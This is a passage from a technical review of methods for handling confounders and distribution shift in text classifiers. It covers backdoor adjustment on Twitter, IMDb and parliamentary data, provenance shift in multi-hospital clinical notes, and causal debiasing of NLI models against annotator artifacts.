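Landeiro and Culotta suspect that sum-out did badly because it has to learn a joint model from limited data. But even a perfect joint model would offer no protection against the confounder, because summing P(y, z|x) over z gives P(y|x), which standard logistic regression already estimates. The poor result for matching is harder to explain, since gendered words should not help to separate two users of the same gender. When the bias is strong, matching must draw many of its partners from a small group, which may have made its weights unreliable.

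The weights are consistent with the undertraining account. With a bias of 90%, strong adjustment only slightly reduced the weights of location words such as "brooklyn", "freeway" and "dodgers", but it moved the weights of gendered words such as "makeup", "bestie" and "leggings" close to zero.

### Counting cases of Simpson's paradox

Shrinking a word's weight does not help if the weight should have the opposite sign. This can happen in Simpson's paradox, where two variables are associated in one direction in the pooled data and in the opposite direction within every group.

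With a small change to the two-source example, pooling the data reverses the direction of the word's association with the label. Suppose that in A, 715 of the 900 texts with the word are positive, as are 85 of the 100 without it. In B, 15 of the 100 texts with the word are positive, as are 185 of the 900 without it. Texts with the word are less likely to be positive in both A (79% against 85%) and B (15% against 21%). In the pooled data, however, 73% of texts with the word are positive, compared with 27% of those without it. A standard classifier would therefore give the word a large positive weight, although the correct weight is slightly negative.

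Landeiro and Culotta counted how many of about 22,000 Twitter features had a weight with one sign when they fitted the model to all the data and the opposite sign when they fitted it to each gender separately. As the training bias became extreme, the share of these features rose quickly for the other methods but stayed roughly constant for strong adjustment. They conclude that adjustment corrects the sign of some weights as well as shrinking the weights of gendered words. Some of the reversals probably arose by chance, because separate fits to small groups are noisy, but chance alone would not obviously favour one method.

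### Film reviews and a change of government

The second dataset contains 50,000 IMDb film reviews. The classifier predicted whether a review was positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. About 18% of the films are horror, but they account for only 5% of the positive reviews.

Both versions of adjustment were again the most robust. Subsampling scored about ten points below the other methods, because positive horror reviews are so rare that making all four combinations equally common leaves little to train on. Across both datasets, Landeiro and Culotta compared strong adjustment with standard logistic regression at 32 levels of shift. Adjustment was significantly better at 19 levels and significantly worse at 8, mostly where training and test data were similar. The difference was not significant at the other 5.

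The third test used a naturally occurring shift. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, trained a classifier to separate Liberal from conservative members of the Canadian Parliament by the words in their speeches. It reached 96.9% accuracy on the English record of question period in the 36th Parliament. But many of the most useful words reflected who was in power. Liberal ministers addressed questioners as "hon. member", and conservative opponents asked "why".

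By the 39th Parliament the Conservatives were in government. "We" now indicated a Conservative speaker instead of a Liberal one, and "prime", as in "Prime Minister", indicated a Liberal. When Hirst and colleagues trained a classifier on one parliament and tested it on the other, its performance fell sharply because it had learned to recognise government and opposition more than ideology.

Landeiro and Culotta used government status as the confounder. They trained on the 36th Parliament, gradually added speakers from the 39th, and tested on other speakers from the 39th. At the start, every Liberal in the training data was in government and every conservative in opposition. Positivity failed completely, since there were no examples of how a Liberal speaks in opposition. The status features alone could explain all the labels, leaving little for the word features to explain.

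With five speakers from the new parliament, subsampling led the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Strong adjustment overtook it after 58 speakers and finished about one point ahead. Landeiro and Culotta suggest that after an extreme and sudden shift, it may be best to discard much of the older data until there are enough new examples to separate the confounder from the label.

### Gradual shifts and choosing the strength

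In 2018, Landeiro and Culotta extended the tests to six datasets. One contains 977,000 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2013 to 2016, labelled by party, with the topic (healthcare or anything else) as the confounder. They trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on tweets by different politicians from later periods.

The correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4, far less than in the constructed Twitter experiment. The F1 score of standard logistic regression still dropped from 0.785 without a shift to 0.64 at the largest shift, where strong adjustment scored about 8 points higher. Political language also changes over time in ways unrelated to healthcare, so confounding shift may not explain the whole drop. The higher score with adjustment is better evidence than the drop itself that confounding shift explains part of it.

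Landeiro and Culotta also found a way to choose v₁ without data from after the shift. They repeatedly subsample the training set into pairs with different biases, fit the model on one half of each pair and test it on the other. They then choose the v₁ that maximises

mean(F1) − (1/λ) × standard deviation(F1)

where λ is a number that expresses the user's priorities. A large λ favours average performance, and a small one favours stability across shifts. On the Twitter data, λ = 1 selects v₁ = 10, a high λ selects 5, and a λ near zero selects 50. The procedure can prepare a model only for shifts in a confounder that the researcher has already identified.

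### When adjusting makes predictions worse

The last two datasets contain Yelp reviews and have two confounders each. The algorithm adds features for both and averages over all four combinations of their values. The number of combinations doubles with each binary confounder, so ten would have 1,024, many with no training examples. When there are too many combinations to count directly, Landeiro and Culotta suggest treating the confounders as independent or modelling them in pairs.

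In the first dataset, the confounders were the business's location (Scotland or Wisconsin) and whether it sold food or drink. Adjustment improved the F1 score by up to 15% over standard logistic regression and never lowered it by more than 2%. The second dataset used the reviewer's gender instead of location. Adjusting for the type of business produced gains of up to 20%, but the method did slightly worse than standard logistic regression when the shift was mainly in gender.

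The formula for omitted variable bias suggests why. Suppose the true relationship is y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε, and z is related to x by z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ, where ε and τ are random errors. Leaving z out of the model changes the coefficient of x from β₁ to β₁ + β₂δ₁. The bias, β₂δ₁, is large only if the confounder z is strongly related to both the label y and the text x.

A classifier predicted gender from Yelp reviews with an F1 score of only 0.64, so δ₁ was small and there was little bias to remove. Sentiment was easy to predict without using gender. Landeiro and Culotta think the added features therefore led mainly to overfitting. They propose setting the strength of adjustment for each confounder by how well the text predicts it, but did not test this. Adjustment can also help with a shift in one direction and hurt with a shift in the other, as it did on hospital notes in *Backdoor Adjustment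 of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*.

### Confounders that must be inferred

Researchers often lack a record of attributes such as age or gender. They can predict these attributes with a second classifier and adjust for the predictions, but errors weaken the method. When Landeiro and Culotta assigned the wrong gender to 20% of the Twitter users, the standard deviation of F1 across different shifts rose from 0.028 to 0.062. The errors make the confounder look less correlated with the label than it is (attenuation bias), so the z features get too little weight and the gendered words keep too much.

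Their 2017 work tested two corrections. One removes users whose predicted gender is uncertain. It brought only slight gains, and requiring 90% confidence removed about half of the training data.

The other correction, correlation matching, keeps all the data. It estimates the true correlation r between label and confounder from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + V_e/V_z)

V_e is the variance of the gender classifier's errors, which the researchers estimate by cross-validation, and V_z is the variance of gender. The algorithm then changes predicted genders one by one, as long as each change brings the observed correlation closer to the estimate. For instance, if the observed correlation is too low and most New Yorkers in the sample are men, the algorithm looks for New Yorkers whom the classifier has labelled as women.

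With a gender classifier that had an F1 score of 0.784, correlation matching improved city predictions by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, close to the results with the true genders. But when the classifier's F1 score fell below about 0.65, matching could make the results less stable than using the uncorrected predictions. The method uses the labels to decide which genders to change, so a poor estimate of r can introduce a false association into the data.

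Correlation matching was less reliable on a harder task, predicting whether 4,084 Twitter users smoked. It scored about 5 points below standard logistic regression when there was no shift, and its accuracy dropped for large shifts in one direction. Adjustment with the true genders had the same 5-point loss, so the loss is not always as small as the roughly 2 points in the city experiment.

Some confounders are neither recorded nor predictable from the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, show that adjusting only for the variables a model can observe leaves bias from the rest. They calculate a limit on the size of this bias rather than remove it. The limit grows with the product of how strongly the missing variables relate to the model's loss and how strongly they relate to the shift. Like β₂δ₁, it is zero if either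 relation is absent. Researchers cannot measure these strengths directly, so they have to judge plausible values by comparison with observed variables. Where a missing variable leaves traces in the text, as the writing habits of SNLI's workers do, a model might instead learn a substitute for it.

### From word weights to neural networks

All of Landeiro and Culotta's experiments used logistic regression on individual words. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, report results for BERT fine-tuned on data with a binary confounder. They tested the models after reversing the correlation between confounder and label, and measured worst-group accuracy.

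Backdoor adjustment did worse than standard training on three of five datasets. For example, it scored 0.38 against 0.51 on online comments, where the confounder was whether a comment mentioned Black people. It did slightly better on a hate speech dataset, scoring 0.53 against 0.51. Tan and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison because it was not designed for models that learn their own features. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because backdoor adjustment ran with default settings, while standard training used tuned ones.

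The log-odds argument applies to any classifier that estimates P(y|x, z) well, so the difficulty probably comes from training. In logistic regression, a fixed set of word features competes with the z features under a single penalty. BERT can change its internal features during training and may learn to recognise the confounder from the text, so adding a feature for z does not constrain it in the same way.

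Balancing the data worked better. On three datasets where the confounder was the source of the text, standard training averaged 0.57. Repeating examples from the rare combinations of source and label raised this to 0.64, and discarding examples from the common ones raised it to 0.65. These were the highest averages among the 18 methods in the main comparison. Discarding data probably harms a pretrained model's performance less than it harmed the IMDb classifier's, because the pretrained model has learned much of the language before training on the labels. Tan and colleagues warn that this would be hard to extend to a confounder with many values, such as hundreds of uncommon illnesses, because the rarest value limits how much data can remain.

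## Clinical notes from several hospitals

A single hospital may not have enough notes on a subject to train a good classifier, so some researchers pool notes from several. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* covers 226 studies, of which 62 (27%) used data from more than one institution. A classifier trained on pooled notes can identify the hospital from its section headings and abbreviations, much as the X-ray classifier identified hospital systems, and then predict the label from how common it is at that hospital. Ding (2024) calls this confounding by provenance in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*.

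Tan and colleagues apply the earlier formula for P(Y|X) to X⊥, the features of a note that do not depend on the label, such as its headings. The prediction within each hospital is then just the hospital's label rate, P(Y|z):

P(Y|X⊥) = Σ_z P(Y|z) P(z|X⊥)

The weights P(z|X⊥) usually stay accurate after deployment because each hospital's style stays the same, but the label rates can change quickly. For example, a hospital might supply training notes selected as likely to mention substance abuse, then send notes from ordinary care once the classifier is in use. The classifier would still identify the hospital correctly and would therefore overestimate substance abuse.

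### Drug abuse in social-history notes

Ding's dissertation includes experiments, published with four colleagues in 2023, that use the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), a set of 4,405 passages about patients' social history. Of these, 2,528 come from notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington Medical Center (UW), and 1,877 from discharge notes of intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III database. The task was to predict whether a passage documents current or past drug abuse, as 41% of the UW passages and 20% of the MIMIC passages do.

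Ding chose drug abuse because its rate differed more between the sources than that of any other outcome considered. The difference probably reflects how SHAC's creators selected the notes. They picked 71% of the training passages by active learning, which here favoured passages with risk factors such as drug use and homelessness. There is therefore little reason to expect the same rates in practice.

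The size and direction of the shift depend on a ratio:

α = P(positive | MIMIC) / P(positive | UW)

For training, Ding and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages with positive rates of 50% for UW and 20% for MIMIC, so α was 0.4. They then drew test sets of 500 passages with α between 0 and 10, keeping each source's share and the overall positive rate the same as in training. If half the passages come from each source, a test set with α = 2.5 reverses the training rates, with 20% positive for UW and 50% for MIMIC. At α = 1, both sources have the same positive rate, so knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. Varying both α and the sources' shares gave 1,287 feasible combinations, and they ran each one five times.

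They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on how well a classifier ranks positive passages above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the fraction of passages that are positive.

The classifier was logistic regression, with or without Landeiro and Culotta's two added features indicating the source. Its input was either a word-presence vector or an embedding from Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model that turns a passage into 384 numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

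With word-presence vectors, the standard classifier scored between 0.87 and 0.95 across the test mixes, and the adjusted one between 0.90 and 0.94. Adjustment raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04 when α was well above its training value. With Sentence-BERT, it raised the score by more at the highest values of α (0.04 to 0.06), but only because the standard classifier had lost more. The adjusted classifier's scores varied more with Sentence-BERT (0.87 to 0.93 with equal shares) than with word-presence vectors.

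When α fell below 0.4, adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 with both representations. This shift strengthens the association from training. UW passages become even more likely to be positive relative to MIMIC passages, which helps a classifier that uses the source as a cue. The cue becomes useless at α = 1 and misleading above it, so adjustment should start to raise the score somewhere between 0.4 and 1.

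The strength of the adjustment mattered less on SHAC than in the Twitter experiment, where raising it from 1 to 10 added about 15 points of accuracy. Strengths of 1, 10 and 100 gave similar scores, although 10 gave the most consistent ones. Changing the penalty on large weights also had only a modest effect. One likely reason is that the association between source and label on SHAC was weaker than the one between gender and city on Twitter. With equal shares, the training correlation was about 0.3 on SHAC, compared with up to 0.8 on Twitter. Both settings affect how much of the association the model attributes to the added features rather than to the text, so they matter less when the association is weak.

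### Measuring robustness by a slope

To compare more methods, Ding fitted a straight line to each classifier's scores:

AUPRC = intercept + β × log₁₀(α_test)

The slope β is the change in score when α increases tenfold. A slope of zero is best because the score then does not depend on the shift. A useless classifier can also have a slope of zero, so Ding also recorded the score at two points, one where the test mix matches the training mix and one where α is inverted.

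Ding trained each classifier once with α = 0.2 and once with α = 5. A classifier that relies on the source should have a negative slope at α = 0.2 and a positive slope at α = 5. The comparison included two more datasets. One combines text messages from therapy clients with transcribed audio diaries of people who hear voices, and the task is to detect distorted thinking. The other combines hate speech written for research with posts from a white supremacist forum.

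The table shows logistic regression results on two of the datasets, with the standard classifier before each arrow and the adjusted one after it.

| Dataset and representation | Training α | Slope | AUPRC, same mix | AUPRC, inverted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC, word presence | 0.2 | −0.047 → −0.006 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| SHAC, word presence | 5 | 0.048 → 0.002 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
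| SHAC, Sentence-BERT | 0.2 | −0.083 → −0.028 | 0.96 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| SHAC, Sentence-BERT | 5 | 0.064 → −0.035 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.94 |
| Distorted thinking, word presence | 0.2 | −0.158 → −0.058 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.68 |
| Distorted thinking, word presence | 5 | 0.113 → −0.058 | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.76 |
| Distorted thinking, Sentence-BERT | 0.2 | −0.216 → −0.149 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
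| Distorted thinking, Sentence-BERT | 5 | 0.079 → −0.173 | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.71 → 0.87 |

Adjustment always improved the score on the inverted mix and lowered it on the original one. On SHAC with word-presence vectors, it came close to the ideal, with slopes near zero and a loss of at most 0.02. It reduced the mean absolute slope across all three datasets by 71% for word-presence vectors (from 0.112 to 0.032) but by only 26% for Sentence-BERT (from 0.108 to 0.080).

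Adjustment seems to remove most of the learned association from Sentence-BERT classifiers. After adjustment, the two slopes for each dataset are nearly the same, although the training associations were opposite. For hate speech, for example, the slopes are −0.049 and −0.044. The classifiers still tilt towards one source, regardless of which source had more positives in training. In the last row of the table, this tilt makes the adjusted classifier do much better on the inverted mix than on the mix it was trained for.

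### What the added features leave in an embedding

The tilt could arise because the added source features absorb differences in style between the sources as well as each source's base rate. Suppose UW passages lie half a unit further along some direction in the embedding than MIMIC passages with the same label, and the classifier gives this direction a weight of 2 because it also separates positive from negative passages. The style of every UW passage then adds 1 to its log-odds. During training, the source features cancel this offset, so the predictions within each source are right.

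At prediction time, the method averages over both sources, so every passage gets the same correction and the offset returns. The odds for a UW passage are then 2.7 times too high relative to a comparable MIMIC passage. The offset depends on the weight and the distance between the sources, which can both stay the same when the label rates change. This would explain why the tilt was so similar for opposite training mixes.

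Word-presence vectors should suffer less from this. An abbreviation that identifies UW but has nothing to do with drug abuse has its own weight, which can shrink to zero. In an embedding, each number may combine subject matter with style, so a weight that helps detect drug abuse can also respond to the source. Training does not discourage such weights, because the source features offset that response. But word-presence vectors do not avoid the problem entirely. On distorted thinking, both of their adjusted slopes were −0.058, perhaps because text messages and speech differ in so many ways.

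Results could also be asymmetrical if one source is harder to classify, a possible exception that Tan and colleagues mention. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to detect dementia from transcripts and found a similar gap between men and women. Even in perfectly balanced data, AUPRC for the two groups differed by 0.07 on one dataset and 0.10 on the other. Sheng and colleagues interpret this as confounding by gender, but the balanced data contained no association between gender and dementia for BERT to learn, so unequal difficulty seems at least as likely.

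Tan and colleagues derive a condition that would exclude the style offset. Suppose a classifier would give a note the same score if another hospital had written it. They prove that its average loss then stays the same however the hospitals' label rates change, provided that the overall label rate does not change. When the label influences the text, the proof needs no further assumption about how text and label are related. Nobody can observe the same note from two hospitals, so in practice they aim for a consequence of this property:

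f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Among notes with the same label, the scores f(X) should be independent of the hospital Z. Adding source features to a logistic regression does not enforce this, because UW passages can still score higher than MIMIC passages with the same label.

### Removing the source from the embedding

Linear concept erasure changes the embedding itself. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies it to document embeddings, replacing each embedding x with Px + b. The matrix P and vector b are the solution to

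minimise E‖Px + b − x‖² subject to Cov(Px + b, Z) = 0

The constraint removes all linear information about the source, so no linear classifier can predict the source more accurately than always guessing the most common one. The objective keeps the change to the embeddings as small as possible.

Erasure would remove the offset in the UW example, but it could also remove part of the signal for drug abuse. If UW has more positive passages, the difference between the average UW and MIMIC embeddings partly reflects drug abuse, and erasure cannot separate that part from style. Balancing the labels across sources before computing P would reduce this problem. *The Medium Is Not the Message* evaluates erasure on tasks such as document similarity and clustering, so its results are only indirect evidence about classification under provenance shift.

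Erasure also requires a record of each document's source. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) studies whether one can instead infer a substitute for the source from how the embeddings cluster.

### Fine-tuned models

Ding also tested methods for two larger models, RoBERTa and Llama-2 7B. DistMatch, Ding's balancing method, equalises the positive rates across sources by resampling or creating new examples. In the table below, logistic regression uses the resampling version, and RoBERTa uses a version with mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels. MMD adds a penalty during training when the model's internal representations differ between sources. DANN trains the model to prevent a second classifier from recognising the source.

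DAPPER edits the weights after training. Ding fine-tunes one copy of the model on the task and another on recognising the source, then uses the weight changes from the second copy to correct the first. The table gives averages over the three datasets and both training mixes, ignoring the signs of the slopes.

| Model | Method | Slope | AUPRC, same mix | AUPRC, inverted mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
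| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | Standard | 0.108 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | Backdoor adjustment | 0.080 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression on Sentence-BERT | DistMatch, resampling | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | DistMatch, mixup | 0.080 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | MMD | 0.054 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | DANN | 0.247 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
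| Llama-2 7B | Standard | 0.119 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 7B | DAPPER | 0.121 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

On the Sentence-BERT embeddings, resampling produced a flatter slope than backdoor adjustment did, and the two methods' scores were nearly the same. The gains for RoBERTa look large partly because standard RoBERTa did poorly, scoring below logistic regression even when the test mix matched the training mix.

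DAPPER scores best on the inverted mix, but it does so by overcorrecting. On distorted thinking with a training α of 0.2, it changed Llama-2's slope from −0.198 to +0.152, and the score on the original mix fell from 0.81 to 0.51. Ding had chosen the strength of the correction by its score on the inverted mix, which favours a model that has learned the opposite bias. DANN overcorrected even more. Ding's result may come from the set-up, because Tan and colleagues saw no such collapse when they used DANN with BERT on SHAC. Its worst-group accuracy on the inverted mix there was 0.85, compared with 0.83 for standard training.

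Sheng and colleagues' Dual Filter also edits weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to detect dementia and another to predict the speaker's gender, finds the weights that changed most in the gender model, and sets some or all of them to zero in the dementia model. This narrowed the gap in false positives between men and women but made dementia detection slightly worse. The method did not work well on the hospital notes in SHAC, where Tan and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 0.82 after the shift. That was slightly lower than with standard training, while balancing the data gave 0.87.

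Stopping training at a different point did not solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues tracked BERT throughout standard training, and its worst-group accuracy on the inverted mix never approached its accuracy on the original mix. A good score on the original mix also did not predict a good score after the shift. However, a linear function of log α explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on each of the three datasets where the confounder was the source. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing a classifier on a range of artificial mixes before deployment, then monitoring α in the incoming notes to estimate its performance.

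Monitoring α requires labels for at least a sample of the new notes. Tan and colleagues also trained with an association in only one direction, and they advise others to test both. In Ding's results for distorted thinking, the effect of adjustment depended on the direction. With Sentence-BERT, adjustment lowered the score on the original mix by 0.01 when the training α was 0.2 and by 0.20 when it was 5.

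## Adjusting for annotator habits that were not recorded

SNLI has no record of its annotators' habits, whereas hospital notes come with a record of the hospital. Nor does it allow training a separate classifier to guess those habits, as Landeiro and Culotta could for a user's gender. *Debiasing NLU models via causal intervention and counterfactual reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) still applies backdoor adjustment to SNLI. It treats the annotators' preferences as an unobserved confounder U that influences both the hypothesis and its label, and the model learns a stand-in for U while it trains on the labels. When the model makes a prediction, a separate step subtracts the effect of the hypothesis alone.

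### How much individual workers differ

Workers have individual habits. For *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the identities of the 380 workers behind 402,517 MultiNLI pairs. BERT's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5% when its input included the worker's identifier. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, it rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

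Differences between annotators seem to matter little for generalisation in MultiNLI. Geva and colleagues tested BERT on examples from small groups of workers who were absent from the training data. Compared with a random split, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points, while the change on MultiNLI ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5. Moving some of an unseen worker's pairs into the MultiNLI training set barely helped, which suggests that some workers wrote harder examples. SNLI was collected with nearly the same procedure, so most of its artifacts probably come from habits that many workers shared.

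### A dictionary for the missing variable

If U were on record, the adjusted prediction for a premise p and hypothesis h would be

P(y|p, do(h)) = Σ_u P(y|p, h, u) P(u)

Tian and colleagues replace the unknown values of U with a dictionary of three vectors. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network, and nothing ties them to actual annotators.

The technique comes from research on images. Qi, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, used a dictionary of 100 vectors in a model that answers a series of questions about a picture. Their hidden confounder is the preferences of the people who wrote and rated the answers. The model compares each vector uᵢ with the dialogue so far, d, and computes a weight:

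aᵢ = softmaxᵢ((W₁d) · (W₂uᵢ))

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weighted sum Σ aᵢuᵢ stands for the average value of U. Tian and colleagues use much the same formula, but compute the weights from the hypothesis.

Other dictionaries have more recognisable contents. In *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model to learn which objects belong together without being misled by confounders such as the table on which a keyboard and mouse usually sit. Each of their 80 entries is the average representation of one labelled kind of object. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) also uses averages by category, while *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) fills its dictionary with randomly chosen correct answers. Researchers can evidently use the same formula with very different ideas of what the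 confounder is.

### Moving the average inside the softmax

A classifier's last layer usually applies softmax to a score f for each label. Averaging over U means computing these probabilities for every u and then taking the mean. To save computation, all these methods average the scores first:

Σ_u P(u) softmax(f(x, u)) ≈ softmax(Σ_u P(u) f(x, u))

The right-hand side is the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM). For each label, it raises the probability under each u to the power P(u) and multiplies the results, then rescales these products to sum to one across labels.

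The approximation works well when U has little effect on the label probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and two equally likely values of U. If a label has probability 0.6 under one value and 0.4 under the other, the true average and the approximation are both 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.2, the true average is about 0.60 but the approximation gives 0.83. With only three vectors, computing the exact sum would take little extra computation.

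The models of Qi and Wang both simplify the score by adding separate contributions from the input and the confounder, as in f(x, u) = Wx + Vu. The average score is then Wx + V·E[u], where E[u] is the average of u. If the weights are P(u), as the backdoor formula requires, E[u] is the same for every input, so the adjustment only adds a constant to each label's score, which an ordinary classifier can already learn. A dictionary in such a model can affect how the classifier treats one text compared with another only if the dictionary's weights depend on the text.

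### Weights that depend on the hypothesis

The weights' dependence on the hypothesis undermines the causal interpretation, because it makes them act like P(u|h) rather than P(u). If the premise adds no information about U, averaging with P(u|h) gives the ordinary conditional probability P(y|p, h), which backdoor adjustment was supposed to replace. The weights in Tian and colleagues' model are learned, so they need not equal the true P(u|h), but nothing in the training pushes them towards P(u).

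Qi and colleagues let their weights vary because the dialogue history influences the users' preferences in their causal graph, which makes P(u|history) the correct weight. They state that this weight must not depend on the current question, and concede that one of their other approximations slightly breaks this rule by using the question type. The hypothesis in Tian and colleagues' formula corresponds to the question here, since it is the text whose effect the adjustment is meant to isolate.

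Fixed weights would satisfy the formula's requirement but would not reveal U. In the earlier two-source example, 740 of the 1,000 texts with a certain word are positive. The adjusted probability is 0.50 if an unrecorded source explains the whole association, and 0.74 if there is no confounder and the word itself determines the label rate. Both explanations fit the pooled data equally well, so no amount of training on texts and labels can distinguish them.

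Statisticians have argued over a similar problem with the deconfounder, Wang and Blei's method for inferring a substitute confounder from the way many causes vary together. *Comment* (2019) objects that the same causes cannot serve both as measurements of a hidden confounder and as the treatments under study. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) defends the method, arguing that a confounder shared by many causes is "effectively observed". It accepts that observational data contain no information about truly unobserved confounders, and still advises researchers to try to measure them. Tian and colleagues' weights seem open to the objection in *Comment*, because the hypothesis is both the evidence about U and the treatment.

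### Did the workers' habits influence the label?

The other difficulty is the arrow from U to the label. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose a rule for drawing such graphs. If people produced one variable in response to another, the one that came first is typically the cause. By this rule, SNLI's labels are a cause of its hypotheses. Jin and colleagues do not classify NLI, but they do classify a review's sentiment as a cause of its text.

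Each worker also wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption, so a worker who often used negation produced no more contradictions than one who avoided it. Habits could still affect the labels a little, for example if other annotators disagreed with a careless worker's label, but the graph is close to U → H ← Y, which has no backdoor path through U. Because this graph has no arrow from H to Y, the causal effect in the formula would be zero, and a classifier that matched the formula would give every label a probability of about one third.

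The gain from worker identifiers in MultiNLI fits this graph. The hypothesis is a collider, so even after we have read the text, knowing who wrote it can help us predict the label. For instance, "not" is stronger evidence of contradiction if the writer rarely uses negation for other labels. The identifier can therefore improve predictions without being a confounder.

Even if the dataset recorded which worker wrote each hypothesis, adjusting for the worker would not remove the artifacts. Suppose half of the workers put "not" in 60% of their contradictions and 10% of their other hypotheses, while the other half put it in 10% of their hypotheses for every label. A hypothesis with "not" is then a contradiction with probability 0.75 if it comes from the first half and 0.33 if it comes from the second. In the pooled data the probability is 0.64, because most of the hypotheses with "not" come from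 the first half. Weighting the two halves equally lowers it only to 0.54. If all workers had the same habit, adjustment would change nothing, and the habits that Gururangan and colleagues describe seem to have been widespread.

A common cause is more plausible for FEVER because its labels are not balanced, so an annotator who liked to negate claims may have produced both more negations and more refuted claims. The model could adjust for this habit only if the vectors were connected to the annotators in some way.

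### Subtracting the hypothesis-only prediction

The subtraction at prediction time does not depend on U. Tian and colleagues regard the direct effect of the hypothesis on the prediction as bias, and predict from the indirect effect that remains. In outline, the new score for each label is

score(y|p, h) − score(y|h)

Suppose a model gives a pair scores of 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 2.4 for contradiction, and the hypothesis alone gives 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. The model would normally answer "contradiction". Subtracting the hypothesis-only scores leaves 1.8, 0.2 and 0.9, so it answers "entailment".

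If the scores are log-probabilities, Bayes' rule gives this step a justification that needs no causal graph:

log P(y|p, h) − log P(y|h) = log P(p|h, y) − log P(p|h)

The last term is the same for all labels, so the rule chooses the label under which this premise is most probable given the hypothesis. On FEVER-Symmetric, the claim alone does not help predict the label, so the subtraction is the right correction as long as P(p|h, y) has not changed since training. The subtraction resembles the logit correction of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, with the hypothesis in place of the confounder. But on ordinary SNLI data the hypothesis helps predict the label, so subtracting its full effect should reduce accuracy.

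### Results, and the case for regularisation

Tian and colleagues tested their method on SNLI and FEVER, and on two harder sets designed to expose bias, SNLI-hard and FEVER-Symmetric. They report that it outperformed earlier debiasing methods on the harder sets and kept its performance on the ordinary ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) includes a table in which three earlier methods scored between 60% and 64% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric.

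The best reply to the causal objections is that the dictionary may work as regularisation. Its three vectors can carry only a coarse summary of the hypothesis, and they might absorb some of the hypothesis's association with the label, as the added features do in Landeiro and Culotta's classifier. But that classifier averages over the confounder's values at prediction time, which cancels what the features absorbed. The dictionary's weights still depend on the hypothesis at prediction time, so any cue the dictionary has absorbed can affect the prediction unless the subtraction removes it.

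Tian and colleagues' ablation separates the dictionary from the subtraction, but it supports this reply only weakly because the differences are small. The two versions of FEVER-Symmetric have 717 and 712 pairs, so one percentage point is about seven pairs. If two models differ in correctness on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 points. Even a clear gain from the dictionary would not establish that it adjusts for annotators' preferences. A useful control would add the same number of parameters with no causal interpretation.

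Qi and colleagues' results show why such a control matters. Their dictionary, which was trained with human ratings of the candidate answers, raised a simple model's ranking score from 57.2 to 72.7 out of 100. Using the same ratings and loss without a dictionary gave 72.4, so nearly all of the gain came from the ratings.

### Subtracting named artifacts

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also subtract a biased prediction, but they name the artifacts in advance. For MultiNLI, their bias model is a logistic regression with three features: the share of overlapping words, and whether the pair fits the subsequence or constituent heuristic. For FEVER it uses negations, the 50 words and word pairs with the highest LMI, and overlap between claim and evidence. The more successful of their two rules is

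score(y) = main(y) − c × bias(y)

where c controls the strength of the correction and is set on validation data.

The causal effect here is on the model's prediction, not the true label. The researchers can run both models and compare their outputs, so they do not need to recover a hidden confounder. They must still know the artifacts and assume that subtracting one prediction from the other isolates the unwanted influence. A related rule in the same work splits the total effect into direct and indirect parts. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues acknowledge that this decomposition is guaranteed only for linear models.

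The table shows accuracy in percent before and after subtraction, averaged over five runs of BERT. Product-of-experts training combines the main model with the bias model, so learning the same cues does less to reduce the main model's training loss. Confidence regularisation makes the main model less certain about examples that the bias model classifies easily.

| Training method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 |
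|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.8 → 84.8 | 65.6 → 68.1 | 86.3 → 86.5 | 57.4 → 58.0 |
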